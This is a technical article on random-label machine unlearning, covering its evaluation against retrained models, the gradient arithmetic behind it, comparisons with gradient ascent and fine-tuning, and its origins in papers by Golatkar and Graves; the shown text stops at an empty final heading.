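# Random-label unlearning: making a model forget data by training it on wrong labels

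## What unlearning asks for and how success is measured

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In random-label unlearning, one of the simplest methods, an engineer replaces the labels of those examples with random ones and briefly trains the model on them, usually alongside the data that the model should keep. Researchers have tried the method on image classifiers and language models. Whether it is fast depends on the definition of forgetting and the baseline for comparison.

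Suppose a company has trained a classifier to estimate people's ages from photographs, and some of the people in the training set ask for their data to be removed. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe a competition built on this scenario, which drew nearly 1,200 teams. Deleting the photographs does not remove their effect on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That effect is hard to isolate because each training update starts from the result of all the earlier ones. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, which Shrishak (2025) interprets as covering both the data and their influence on the model. Shrishak's *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* is an expert report for the European Data Protection Board and does not necessarily reflect the Board's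 official position.

In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, writes that privacy teams often delete the source records and keep them out of future training runs, but leave existing models unchanged. Kota thinks unlearning is too hard to verify to be the basis for legal compliance, but concedes that no enforcement case has yet tested the practice of leaving models unchanged.

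### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set is the photographs in the deletion request, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The original model is the company's classifier at the time of the request, and the retrained model is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The forget set had no influence on the retrained model, so the retrained model shows what correct forgetting looks like.

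Training involves chance, in the starting parameters and in the order of the data, so two retrained models never come out quite alike. The formal definition therefore compares probabilities. An unlearning procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible parameter values,

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, and the procedure is exact unlearning. Small values mean that an observer could hardly tell which procedure had produced a given model.

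Retraining from scratch is exact, and so is SISA, a scheme that splits the training data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and retrains only the sub-models whose shards held the deleted examples. This saves no computation when the deleted examples lie in every shard, and the company must have set up its training this way from the start. Approximate unlearning, which includes random-label unlearning, adjusts the original model to resemble the retrained one with less computation than retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues note that, for deep networks, nobody can generally derive the ε and δ of such methods from theory, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

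A model can therefore forget an example successfully and still classify it correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as removing only the extra knowledge the model gained by training on the forget set. The model may keep whatever a model retrained without that set can work out from similar examples. The paper proposes calling this goal "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample.

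*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) reviews two objections to using a retrained model as the standard. First, training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost the same parameters, so closeness to a retrained model's parameters does not prove that the forgotten data's influence is gone. Second, retraining with different settings produces a different model, so a method may score poorly only because it was compared with one particular retrained model. Comparing predictions instead of parameters, and averaging over several retrained models, weakens both objections but does not fully answer them.

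### Loss, logits and gradient steps

For each image, a classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j. Training usually measures the model's error with the cross-entropy loss, which for one example equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the labelled class. The loss is about 0.02 when p is 0.98 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

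The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest. An ordinary training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L,

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the average loss on the batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. One pass through the data is an epoch. The label enters only by picking out whose probability goes into the loss, so a changed label changes the direction of the step.

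### Three baselines

Three procedures built from the same kind of step serve as points of comparison for random-label unlearning.

Retain-only fine-tuning continues ordinary training of the original model on the retain set alone. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to forget data they are no longer trained on. Kurmanji and colleagues found that it preserved performance but forgot poorly. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) searched harder for good settings in *Deep Unlearn*, a benchmark of 18 methods on image classifiers, and judged it a reliable baseline.

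Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the training step and applies it to the forget set with its true labels, θ ← θ + η∇L_F, so that the loss on those examples rises. According to *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), a memorised example has an unnaturally small loss, and raising that loss undoes some of the memorising. But the loss, −log p, has no upper limit, and the procedure doesn't indicate when it has returned to a natural level, so somebody has to decide when to stop. An older procedure, also called gradient ascent, stored the parameter updates made during training and later subtracted those that involved the forget set. The version in common use doesn't require stored updates.

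NegGrad+, which Kurmanji and colleagues proposed as a stronger baseline, takes both kinds of step together:

θ ← θ − η(∇L_R − β∇L_F),

with L_R the loss on a batch from the retain set, L_F the loss on a batch from the forget set, and β a weight that balances the two. The retain-set term pulls the model back when ascent begins to damage what it should keep, and *The Unseen Threat* (2026) credits that term with making NegGrad+ the more stable of the two ascent methods.

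### A whole class or scattered examples

How a retrained model classifies the forget set depends on what remains in the training data. Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025), in *CoUn*, trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they left out every truck, the retrained model classified none of the omitted trucks correctly, because it had no trucks to learn from. It classified 69% of them as automobiles, 13% as airplanes and 13% as ships. When they instead left out a random tenth of all the images, the retrained model classified 97.4% of the omitted trucks correctly, because it had learned from the trucks that remained.

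Accuracy near zero on the forgotten data is the right target when a model must forget a whole class, but not when it must forget scattered examples from classes it must still recognise. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) treats low forget-set accuracy as inapplicable in the scattered case for this reason. Most deletion requests from individual users resemble that case, except in systems such as a face recogniser where each person is a class.

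The target is easier to see on CIFAR-100 because the task is harder, with 100 classes of 600 images each. Cadet and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 42,500 of these images, then chose 4,250 of those at random as the forget set. Their averages over ten random starts were as follows.

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 98% | 56% | 73% |
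| Retrained | 100% | 55% | 55% | 49% |

Retain, forget and test accuracy are the shares of correct predictions on the retain set, the forget set and unseen images. The retrained model was not trained on the forget set, so it scores 55% there, the same as on unseen images. The original model scores 98% on the forget set, and about 43 percentage points of that come from having trained on those images. A good unlearning method removes those points and no more. Pushing forget accuracy down to zero would put it 55 points below the retrained model's, and below even the 1% expected from random guessing among 100 classes.

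### Over-forgetting and membership inference

A model over-forgets when it does worse on the forget set than the retrained model does. This is a privacy problem because an unusually bad result on an example can reveal that it was removed. Kurmanji and colleagues saw this with their own method, SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from those of the original model. When they used it to forget part of one CIFAR-10 class, an attacker could separate forgotten images from unseen ones with 78% accuracy, up from 65% before unlearning. They then went back to an earlier point in the unlearning run, when the error on the forget set was close to that on comparable held-out images, and the attacker's accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 54% against a retrained model.

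The target error on the forget set also depends on why the data is being deleted. If the set contains harmful or outdated associations that the model should never reproduce, Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest possible error on it, even if that exceeds the retrained model's error. Terminology is also unsettled. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) uses "over-unlearning" for damage to the model's performance on data it should keep, which is a separate problem from over-forgetting.

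These experiments use a membership inference attack, which predicts from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. In its basic form, the tester computes the model's loss on forget-set examples and an equal number of held-out examples, fits a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups by their losses, and tests it on losses not used for fitting. An accuracy of 50% is chance, meaning the classifier cannot tell the groups apart. On CIFAR-100, the attack reached 73% against the original model and 49% against the retrained one.

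A result near 50% does not by itself show that unlearning worked because, as Shrishak notes, a well-built model may resist the attack before any unlearning takes place. The test can also raise false alarms. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it flagged a tenth of the forget-set images as members for all ten retrained models, none of which had trained on them. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that comparing forgotten images with ordinary test images is also unreliable when a whole class is forgotten. The forgotten images all come from that class and the test images from others, so the model's outputs on them differ whatever the unlearning method did. Stronger attacks examine each example separately, using many additional models.

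### What "faster" can mean

The remaining measure is speed. Cadet and colleagues divide the time retraining takes by the time the unlearning method takes on the same machine, so a value of 5 means unlearning takes a fifth as long as retraining. Not every claim that a method forgets faster refers to this ratio.

Some measures are based on the number of training steps until forget accuracy falls. *Deep Unlearning* (2023), a study of class forgetting, ran gradient ascent and NegGrad+ for 500 steps each, and had NegGrad+ switch to repairing retained performance once forget accuracy dropped below 10%. That threshold suits a forgotten class, but for scattered CIFAR-100 images the target is 55%, so a method that reaches 10% has forgotten too much, however quickly it got there. Steps also differ in how much computation they need, since a NegGrad+ step requires gradients on two batches and a gradient-ascent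 step requires them on only one.

Other claims compare a method with retraining, which is the comparison that matters to a company with a deletion request. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, random-label unlearning ran 3.7 times faster than retraining, and retain-only fine-tuning 5.2 times faster. These savings are useful, but the competition on the age classifier limited methods to roughly 20% of retraining time, and a speed-up of 3.7 would not have met that limit. The speed-ups also exclude the time spent searching for good settings. Cadet and colleagues made 300 trial runs per method. Even if each run took only a fortieth of the retraining time, 300 runs would take longer than seven retrainings. They also scored each trial partly by how closely its accuracy matched that of a retrained model, and a company that already had the retrained model would not need to unlearn.

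The claim that random-label unlearning is faster than gradient ascent is much harder to support. Gradient ascent ran 40 times faster than retraining in the same experiment, so random-label unlearning took about eleven times as long as gradient ascent. However, gradient ascent ruined the classifier, reducing retain accuracy to 34% and test accuracy to 24%. It can also lose its speed advantage when the goal is stricter than a change in accuracy. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, analysed a very small network that can solve its task through either a shortcut or a more complex feature. Deleting the forget set makes retraining favour the complex feature. They proved that gradient ascent can need almost as much training time as retraining to reach the same balance between the two features. In their model, random-label unlearning never reached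 that balance, however long it ran.

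## The random-label procedure

Random-label unlearning uses an ordinary training loop, except for the wrong labels. The common form runs as follows.

1. Start from the parameters of the original model.
2. Replace the true label y of each forget-set example with a label ỹ, drawn at random from the other classes.
3. Mix these examples with the retain set, which keeps its true labels, and divide the mixture into batches.
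4. For each batch, compute the loss and take an ordinary training step, θ ← θ − η∇L.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of epochs, then delete the forget set.

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, write the quantity to be minimised as the average loss on the relabelled forget set plus a weight times the average loss on the retain set. With the cross-entropy loss this is

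L(θ) = (1/n_F) Σ_F −log p(ỹ | x) + λ (1/n_R) Σ_R −log p(y | x),

where n_F and n_R are the sizes of the two sets, p(y | x) is the probability the model gives label y for image x, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. NegGrad+ has the same two parts, but its forget term keeps the true label and carries a minus sign. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators*, print the two objectives one after the other and call the random-label one "label obfuscation".

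Many implementations have no explicit λ. They pool the two sets and average the loss over all the images, which amounts to setting λ = n_R/n_F. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Cadet and colleagues, with 38,250 images to keep and 4,250 to forget, pooling gives λ = 9. When 100 of 50,000 images are to be forgotten, λ is 499, so the relabelled images contribute very little to the training signal.

### One batch by hand

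For example, a classifier sorts photographs into three classes: cat, dog and truck. In a batch of three photographs, the one to forget shows a cat. The original model gives it a probability of 0.98 for cat and 0.01 each for dog and truck. The random draw relabels it as a dog.

| Photograph | Set | Label in training | Probability of that label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Forget | Dog | 0.01 | 4.61 |
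| Dog | Retain | Dog | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Truck | Retain | Truck | 0.90 | 0.11 |

With λ = 1, the total loss is 4.61 plus the retain average of 0.08, or 4.69, and nearly all of it comes from the cat photograph. With its true label, the photograph would have had a loss of 0.02 and almost no effect on the model.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the probability of that class, minus one if the class is the label. For the cat photograph labelled "dog", the gradients are 0.98 for cat, −0.99 for dog and 0.01 for truck. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a training step acts directly on the logits with a learning rate of 1. The cat logit then falls by 0.98 and the dog logit rises by 0.99, and the softmax gives new probabilities of 0.91 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.02 for truck. After two more steps with the same label, cat is at 0.34 and dog is at 0.61, so the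 model now misclassifies the photograph.

In a real network the step changes parameters that all photographs share, so training one cat towards "dog" also shifts the model's predictions for other cats. The retain set is meant to correct this, but its gradient is small at first because the model already classifies those photographs well. In this batch, the retained dog's gradient on its dog logit is 0.025, about a fortieth of the relabelled cat's gradient on its dog logit. The retain set's gradient grows once the wrong labels begin to worsen the model's predictions on retained photographs.

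### Which labels to draw, and how often

Researchers differ on whether the randomly drawn label can be the true one. Habbati and colleagues exclude the true label, and so does *SalUn* (2023), which applies random-label training only to the parameters with the largest gradients on the forget set. Cadet and colleagues draw uniformly from all classes, as do de Santana and Cordeiro in *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), which uses unlearning to repair models trained on mislabelled images.

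When the draw covers all classes, about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 forget set receives its true label by chance. If the engineer draws only once, those images keep their true labels for the whole run, and training reinforces what it should remove. Excluding the true label avoids this but sets a harsher target, since a model that fitted such labels perfectly on average would give the true class zero probability and do worse on the forget set than random guessing. With only two classes, exclusion also leaves one possible label, so the draw is no longer random. Fitting either kind of label fully is unsuitable for scattered examples, because a retrained model may still classify most of them correctly. The engineer therefore has to stop well before the model fits the random labels.

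The second choice is how often to draw the wrong labels. The published pseudocode of *SalUn* fixes them before the first epoch. Cadet and colleagues draw new ones at every epoch and call the procedure Successive Random Labels. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) also describes labels that change each epoch. Redrawing matters because a network can memorise a fixed wrong label as it memorised the true one, but has no stable answer to learn when the label keeps changing. A result for "random labels" can refer to either procedure, so readers have to check which one a paper used. Some later methods, such as the one in *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* (2025), instead pick the class closest to the original label.

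### The retain set, the learning rate and the number of epochs

Some versions leave out the retain set. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, define random labelling as training on the relabelled forget set alone. This saves time and avoids processing the rest of the data again, but they warn that methods of this kind often reduce accuracy on the retain set. In their tests, random labelling scored well on CIFAR-10 and much worse on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million images. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) uses a fraction of the retain set when the full set is too large.

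Random-label unlearning spends most of its training time on the retain set. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, an epoch over both sets covers 42,500 images, compared with 4,250 for the forget set alone. This helps explain why random-label unlearning was much slower there than gradient ascent.

The learning rate and the number of epochs determine how much unlearning changes the model. De Santana and Cordeiro trained their original models for 200 epochs at a learning rate of 0.02, then ran random-label unlearning for 10 epochs at 0.013. For gradient ascent they used 0.0001, which is 130 times smaller, because a larger rate could make its unbounded loss diverge within a few steps. The loss on relabelled data has a minimum, so random-label unlearning can use a rate close to that of ordinary training.

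De Santana and Cordeiro's timings show that random-label unlearning is faster than retraining because it processes far fewer images. In one test on CIFAR-100, the forget set was the half of the training images that carried wrong labels. Retraining made 200 passes over the other 25,000 images, or 5 million image presentations, and took 15.1 minutes. Random-label unlearning made 10 passes over all 50,000 images, or half a million presentations, and took 1.15 minutes, about one-thirteenth of the time. Its test accuracy was about three percentage points lower than retraining's. They wanted to recover accuracy and ran no membership attack, so the test doesn't show whether the method protects privacy.

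The speed-up varies even within one benchmark. Cadet and colleagues tuned the method separately for each dataset. With ResNet-18, it was 3.7 times faster than retraining on CIFAR-100 and 24.9 times faster on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. A speed-up figure for random labels therefore means little without the dataset and settings.

### Several wrong labels for each example

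Li and Ghosh (2023), in *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning*, handle deletion requests one at a time. For each deleted example, they make several copies, give each copy a different wrong label, and train the model on all the copies in a single small batch. In the full version, the wrong labels cover every class except the true one. They use a single batch because separate steps would change the parameters more often and reduce accuracy more.

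When every wrong label is included, the update no longer depends on a random draw. The cat photograph in the worked batch would have one copy labelled "dog" and one labelled "truck", and averaging their gradients gives 0.98 for cat and −0.49 for each of the others. The cat logit falls exactly as fast as before, but the other two rise equally, so the model is not pushed towards one particular wrong answer.

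The work for each request depends on the number of copies, not the size of the training set, whereas retraining goes through all the remaining data. Li and Ghosh tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with a small convolutional network. Test accuracy was 99.02% after 100 deletions, compared with 99.03% for retraining, but fell to 96.99% after 600 deletions, compared with 99.14% for retraining. They suggest retraining from scratch once deletions reach a set limit, and give 600, or 1% of the training set, as a reasonable one.

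The outcome also depended heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. With AdaDelta, which adapts its own step sizes, the model lost no accuracy over 50 to 400 deletions. Plain gradient descent preserved accuracy only for small numbers of deletions. With Adam, a very common optimiser that is also adaptive, accuracy fell quickly to the 10% expected from guessing at all three learning rates tested.

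It is less clear whether the method makes the model forget anything. Li and Ghosh call its effectiveness "self-explanatory", arguing that the wrong labels counteract the earlier training, and they report no membership attack. Accuracy can't settle the question either, because MNIST is so easy that a model classifies nearly all of the deleted images correctly whether or not it trained on them. After 100 deletions, the model classified 99.00% of them correctly, the same share as the original model and the retrained one.

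### Origin and names

The method first appeared as a baseline for a different technique. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) proposed making a network forget by adding noise to its parameters, and compared this with four simpler procedures. One of them, "Random Labels", resampled the labels of the forget set and trained on all the data for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. They tested it with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on a set of ten celebrities' faces. Each model misclassified the following share of forget-set images.

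| Data to forget | Retrained model | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | 100% | 88% |
| 100 images from one CIFAR-10 class | 19% | 0% |
| All images of one celebrity | 100% | 90% |
| 100 images of one celebrity | 15% | 6% |

When the procedure was applied to a whole class, the error was near 90%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. When it was applied to a hundred CIFAR-10 images, the model still classified all of them correctly. A likely reason is the pooling described above, since each wrong label appeared once per epoch among tens of thousands of correct ones.

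Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, then proposed relabelling as a method in its own right. Their names for the paper's two methods have caused confusion ever since. They called relabelling "Unlearning" and used "Amnesiac Unlearning" for the other method, which subtracts the stored updates of every batch that contained deleted data.

Later papers often use "amnesiac" for random labelling, although the name belongs to a method that reverses stored updates. De Santana and Cordeiro write that random labelling "follows the Amnesiac paradigm", and Habbati and colleagues list "amnesiac relabeling" among the known approaches. Readers therefore have to check which method an "amnesiac" baseline uses, because reversal requires updates saved from the start of training, while relabelling works on any trained model. Papers also differ on whom they credit for random labelling.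 Habbati and colleagues cite Golatkar and colleagues, as do Kim and colleagues, while de Santana and Cordeiro cite Graves and colleagues.

### What Graves and colleagues found

To forget a class, Graves and colleagues gave every example in it a random wrong label. To forget selected examples, they replaced each one with a few copies that had random wrong labels. The copies increase the number of wrong-label steps per epoch, which may make up for the earlier baseline's weakness on small forget sets. A company must keep the personal data while the procedure runs, but Graves and colleagues considered this acceptable because the law allows up to a month for deletion.

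All the paper's experiments used ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-100. The baseline, misleadingly called "naive retraining", was fine-tuning on only the retained data. The paper's finding that relabelling makes a model forget quickly is therefore relative to this fine-tuning, not to training from scratch.

On CIFAR-100, relabelling cut accuracy on the deleted data to a very low level within 2 epochs and to almost zero after 5. Retain-only fine-tuning still left it at about 40% after 10 epochs. Accuracy on the other data stayed high with both methods. Reversing the stored updates immediately removed the model's ability to recognise the deleted data, but it also lowered accuracy on everything else until some further training restored it. About 6% of the training batches had contained deleted data.

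Graves and colleagues then attacked the models in two ways. One was a model inversion attack, which starts from an almost blank image and adjusts its pixels until the model assigns it strongly to a chosen class, to try to reveal what that class looks like. They chose the digit 3 in MNIST. After 10 epochs of retain-only fine-tuning, the attack still produced a somewhat recognisable 3, whereas relabelling made the images useless almost immediately. They judged the images by eye because they had found no good way to measure recognisability.

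The second attack was membership inference against selected CIFAR-100 examples. Its recall, the share of those examples it correctly identified as training data, changed as follows.

| | Retain-only fine-tuning | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| After 1 epoch | 0.092 | 0 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.059 | 0 |
| After 3 epochs | 0 | 0 |

Reversing the stored updates brought recall to zero before any further training. Relabelling was again faster than retain-only fine-tuning, but only by two epochs, and most of the drop in recall happened in the first epoch with both methods. The numbers seem to come from few examples, since the unrounded values match 116, 11 and 7 out of 119.

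A recall of zero is hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison. Such attacks produce false positives, so this one should flag a few of the deleted examples even in a retrained model. If it flags none after unlearning, the model may have over-forgotten. Graves and colleagues did not report how often the attack flagged unseen images, and they acknowledged that none of their tests measures how much information a model retains.

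They did not test gradient ascent, so their results do not show how relabelling compares with methods that raise the loss directly. The results do support the claim that, on these two datasets, relabelling makes a model forget faster than retain-only fine-tuning does.

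## Why wrong labels can forget quickly

Retain-only fine-tuning, the baseline that Graves and colleagues used, is fairly easy to beat because it never trains on the deleted examples. Gradient ascent does train on them, but wrong labels may work faster because their first steps are larger. When a model has memorised an example, the true label gives ascent almost no gradient, while a wrong label gives a large one.

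### The gradient for a true label and for a wrong one

For an example with label y, the cross-entropy loss written in terms of the logits is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j).

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is −1 if k is the label and 0 if it is not. The derivative of the second term is e^(z_k) divided by Σ_j e^(z_j), which is the softmax probability p_k. Together they give the rule used earlier for the cat photograph,

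∇_z L = p − e_y,

where p is the list of predicted probabilities and e_y is the one-hot label, a list with 1 at the labelled class and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose a ten-class classifier gives a memorised image a probability of 0.99 for its true class and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine, about 0.0011 each. The gradients are as follows.

| | True label | One wrong label |
|---|---|---|
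| True class | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| Class of the wrong label | 0.0011 | −0.9989 |
| Each of the other eight classes | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.011 | 1.41 |

Gradient ascent follows the gradient of the loss on the correct label. Random-label unlearning steps against the gradient of the loss on a wrong label, which is about 130 times longer. If the model is even more confident in the correct label, with a probability of 0.999, the ratio is about 1,300.

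Training updates the model's parameters, so the gradient with respect to the logits must be converted into a gradient with respect to the parameters. The chain rule does this by multiplying the logit gradient by a matrix that describes how each logit responds to each parameter. This matrix depends on the image and the model but not on the label, so it is the same for both methods. It can scale some directions more than others, but it doesn't make up for a logit gradient that is close to zero.

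Di, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* that gradient ascent has a limited effect because the gradients of well-memorised data have almost vanished by the end of training. Yang (2025) adds in *CE-U* that the ascent gradient later becomes too large, when the model has lost confidence in the true label and needs little further change.

### The average over many draws

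A single wrong label pushes the model towards one class. Over many draws from the nine wrong classes, the average label is 0 for the true class and 1/9 for each of the others. The average gradient is then 0.99 for the true class and −0.11 for each of the others, which is exactly −99 times the gradient for the true label. Since a training step subtracts the gradient and gradient ascent adds it, the average random-label step is 99 times as long as the ascent step and in the same direction. This holds for the parameters as well as the logits. Individual draws vary around this average, which acts as a kind of noise.

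If the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes, both methods move the logits along the same line and differ only in how far they move them. If p is the probability of the true class, a step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the true class's logit by the following amounts.

| p | Gradient ascent (1 − p) | Wrong labels only (p) | Labels from all ten classes (p − 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
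| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

Wrong labels lower p quickly at first and slowly later, while ascent does the reverse. If each step acts directly on the logits, wrong labels bring p from 0.99 to below 0.5 in 5 steps, while ascent needs about 95. Ascent then needs only five or six more steps to reach 0.01, while wrong labels need about 90 more. The advantage of wrong labels is therefore 99-fold on the first step but only about nineteenfold over all the steps to 0.5, and it disappears if the aim is to drive p close to zero. These figures count steps rather than time, and an ascent step usually takes less compute.

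The two-class model of Dolgova and colleagues shows the same pattern. They study gradient flow, the limit in which training takes extremely short steps, and measure confidence by the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the other's. The time needed to reach a margin m in training grows roughly as e^m, because the gradient fades as the model becomes confident. Ascent has to go back through the same flat region, so it can take almost as long as retraining. With random labels, the gradient is nearly at full strength there, so the time needed grows only in proportion to m. If only the shortcut contributes to the prediction and its strength is 1, the equations give about 22,000 units of time for ascent to reduce the margin from 10 to 1 and about 20 for random labels, although the state that random labels reach is still not the retrained one.

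### Whether a higher learning rate closes the gap

The factor of 99 is only a difference in scale, so a higher learning rate can make up for it at first. In the worked example, running ascent at 99 times the learning rate makes the first step exactly equal to the average random-label step. That step lowers p from 0.99 to 0.97, and the second lowers it to 0.56, where the gradient is more than 40 times as large as at the start. The third step then shifts the gap between the true class's logit and the others by 48, leaving the true class with a probability of about 10⁻²¹. A learning rate that suits the start of ascent is far too high by the third step, so an engineer would have to lower it as the model loses confidence.

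Engineers tend to choose low learning rates for ascent, as de Santana and Cordeiro did, even though the first step would suggest a high one. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) likewise uses a smaller step for ascent on the forget set than for training on the retain set, to limit instability. A low rate protects the model at the end of the run, but it also delays forgetting at the beginning.

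Gradient ascent isn't slow when its step size suits the example being deleted. In the two-layer networks studied in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, the trained parameters are close to a weighted sum over the training examples. The deleted example's coefficient in that sum determines the right step size, and if the coefficient is zero, no step is needed. Deep networks have no comparable formula, so engineers have to find the step size by trial and error.

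An optimiser that rescales gradients can do part of this work. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares, and takes a step of about

η × m / √v.

If every gradient becomes 99 times smaller, so do m and √v, and Adam's step stays the same. On its first step, Adam moves each parameter by about η in the direction set by the gradient's sign. It therefore removes the initial difference in step size between ascent and wrong labels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to the denominator. It also limits the later overshoot, since larger gradients increase the denominator too. The same rescaling may explain why accuracy collapsed when Li and Ghosh used Adam for random relabelling, because parameters that have little to do with the deleted image could still take full-length steps.

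Gradient ascent also weights the examples in a batch unequally, and neither remedy corrects this. If one image has p = 0.9 and another has p = 0.999, their pushes under ascent are 0.1 and 0.001, so the less memorised image counts a hundred times as much. With wrong labels the pushes are 0.9 and 0.999, which are almost equal. A higher learning rate multiplies both pushes by the same number, and Adam acts on the batch's combined gradient, to which the second image contributes almost nothing. This is a stronger argument for wrong labels than the 130-fold ratio, because the best-memorised examples are often the ones that most need to be forgotten after a deletion request.

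The advantage comes from minimising the cross-entropy towards a target that differs from the model's current prediction, and the target need not be random. Yang's method takes the model's current probabilities, removes the true class, and scales up the rest to add to one. With this as the target, the push on the true class's logit is again p.

*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, a 2026 paper on language models that fill in masked words, shows that the form of the loss also matters. It compares two ways of pulling a prediction q towards a fixed target t. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(a‖b) = Σ a_k log(a_k/b_k), which measures how much two distributions differ. Minimising KL(t‖q) gives the cross-entropy gradient, q − t. Minimising KL(q‖t) gives a gradient that almost vanishes when the model is confident, whatever the target. In the worked example, with equal probabilities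 as the target, the gradient for the true class is 0.89 with the first form and 0.07 with the second.

### Where each method stops

Gradient ascent has no stopping point because its loss has no maximum. As the loss keeps rising, the model assigns nearly all its probability to some wrong class j, so the gradient approaches e_j − e_y, which has a length of 1.41, instead of shrinking to zero. In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) prove that the logits then grow without bound. If the inputs to the network's last layer stay bounded, that layer's weights must also grow without bound. Otherwise, the gradients for those weights become arbitrarily large at some steps. The proof covers ascent alone, but in the paper's experiments on language models, the weights also grew excessively when training included data to be kept.

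*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) notes that there is no established rule for how many updates to run. It is hard to choose when to stop in the worked example, where almost nothing happens for 90 steps and most of the change comes in the next ten.

Labels redrawn from all K classes do have a stopping point. Averaged over the draws, the loss on an image is

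−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k,

which is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. For ten classes the minimum is log 10, or about 2.3. The average push is zero there, and if the true class falls below 0.1 the push reverses and raises it again. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* draws the same contrast: random labels aim at random guessing, and ascent at misclassification.

Excluding the true label from the random draw moves the endpoint to zero probability for the true class. The average loss becomes −(1/(K − 1)) times the sum of log p_k over the wrong classes. With ten classes, it falls towards log 9, about 2.2, as the true class's probability approaches zero, but no finite logits reach that limit. Unlike in gradient ascent, the gradient shrinks along the way, so the logits move apart slowly instead of exploding.

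Training on a retain set at the same time does not necessarily change the model's final predictions on the forget set. Dolgova and colleagues prove that when their model trains on random labels for the forget set and trains normally on the retain set, it still ends up assigning equal probabilities to the classes on forgotten examples, while its confidence on retained examples grows without limit. Their model is very small, and a deep network may not be able to treat two similar photographs so differently when one is in the forget set and the other is in the retain set.

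None of these endpoints matches the retrained model. That model still recognises most deleted examples if they were scattered across classes, and if a whole class was deleted, it mistakes that class mainly for similar ones. Random labels, on average, make "automobile" and "frog" equally likely answers for a truck. Random-label unlearning therefore depends on early stopping, as gradient ascent does, but the engineer has more room for error because the steps get shorter near the end, whereas those of ascent get longer.

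Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, attribute part of the problem to wrong labels carrying no information about which of the remaining classes resemble the image. They instead train the model to match its original probabilities, with the forgotten class set to zero and the rest scaled up, so the target for a forgotten dog image can still give "cat" a higher probability than "lorry". They had ResNet-18 forget one CIFAR-10 class using only the forget set. On test images from the other nine classes, accuracy was 95.0% with this target and 82.2% with random labels, compared with 95.2% for a retrained model.

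They also flattened their target in stages towards equal probabilities for all wrong classes, which is the average target of random wrong labels. At the flattest setting, accuracy on the other nine classes fell to 18.8%, while accuracy on the forgotten class stayed at zero. Random labels kept accuracy on the other classes far higher, so the average target can't be the only cause of the damage. The number and size of the training steps probably matter too.

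### Labels drawn only once

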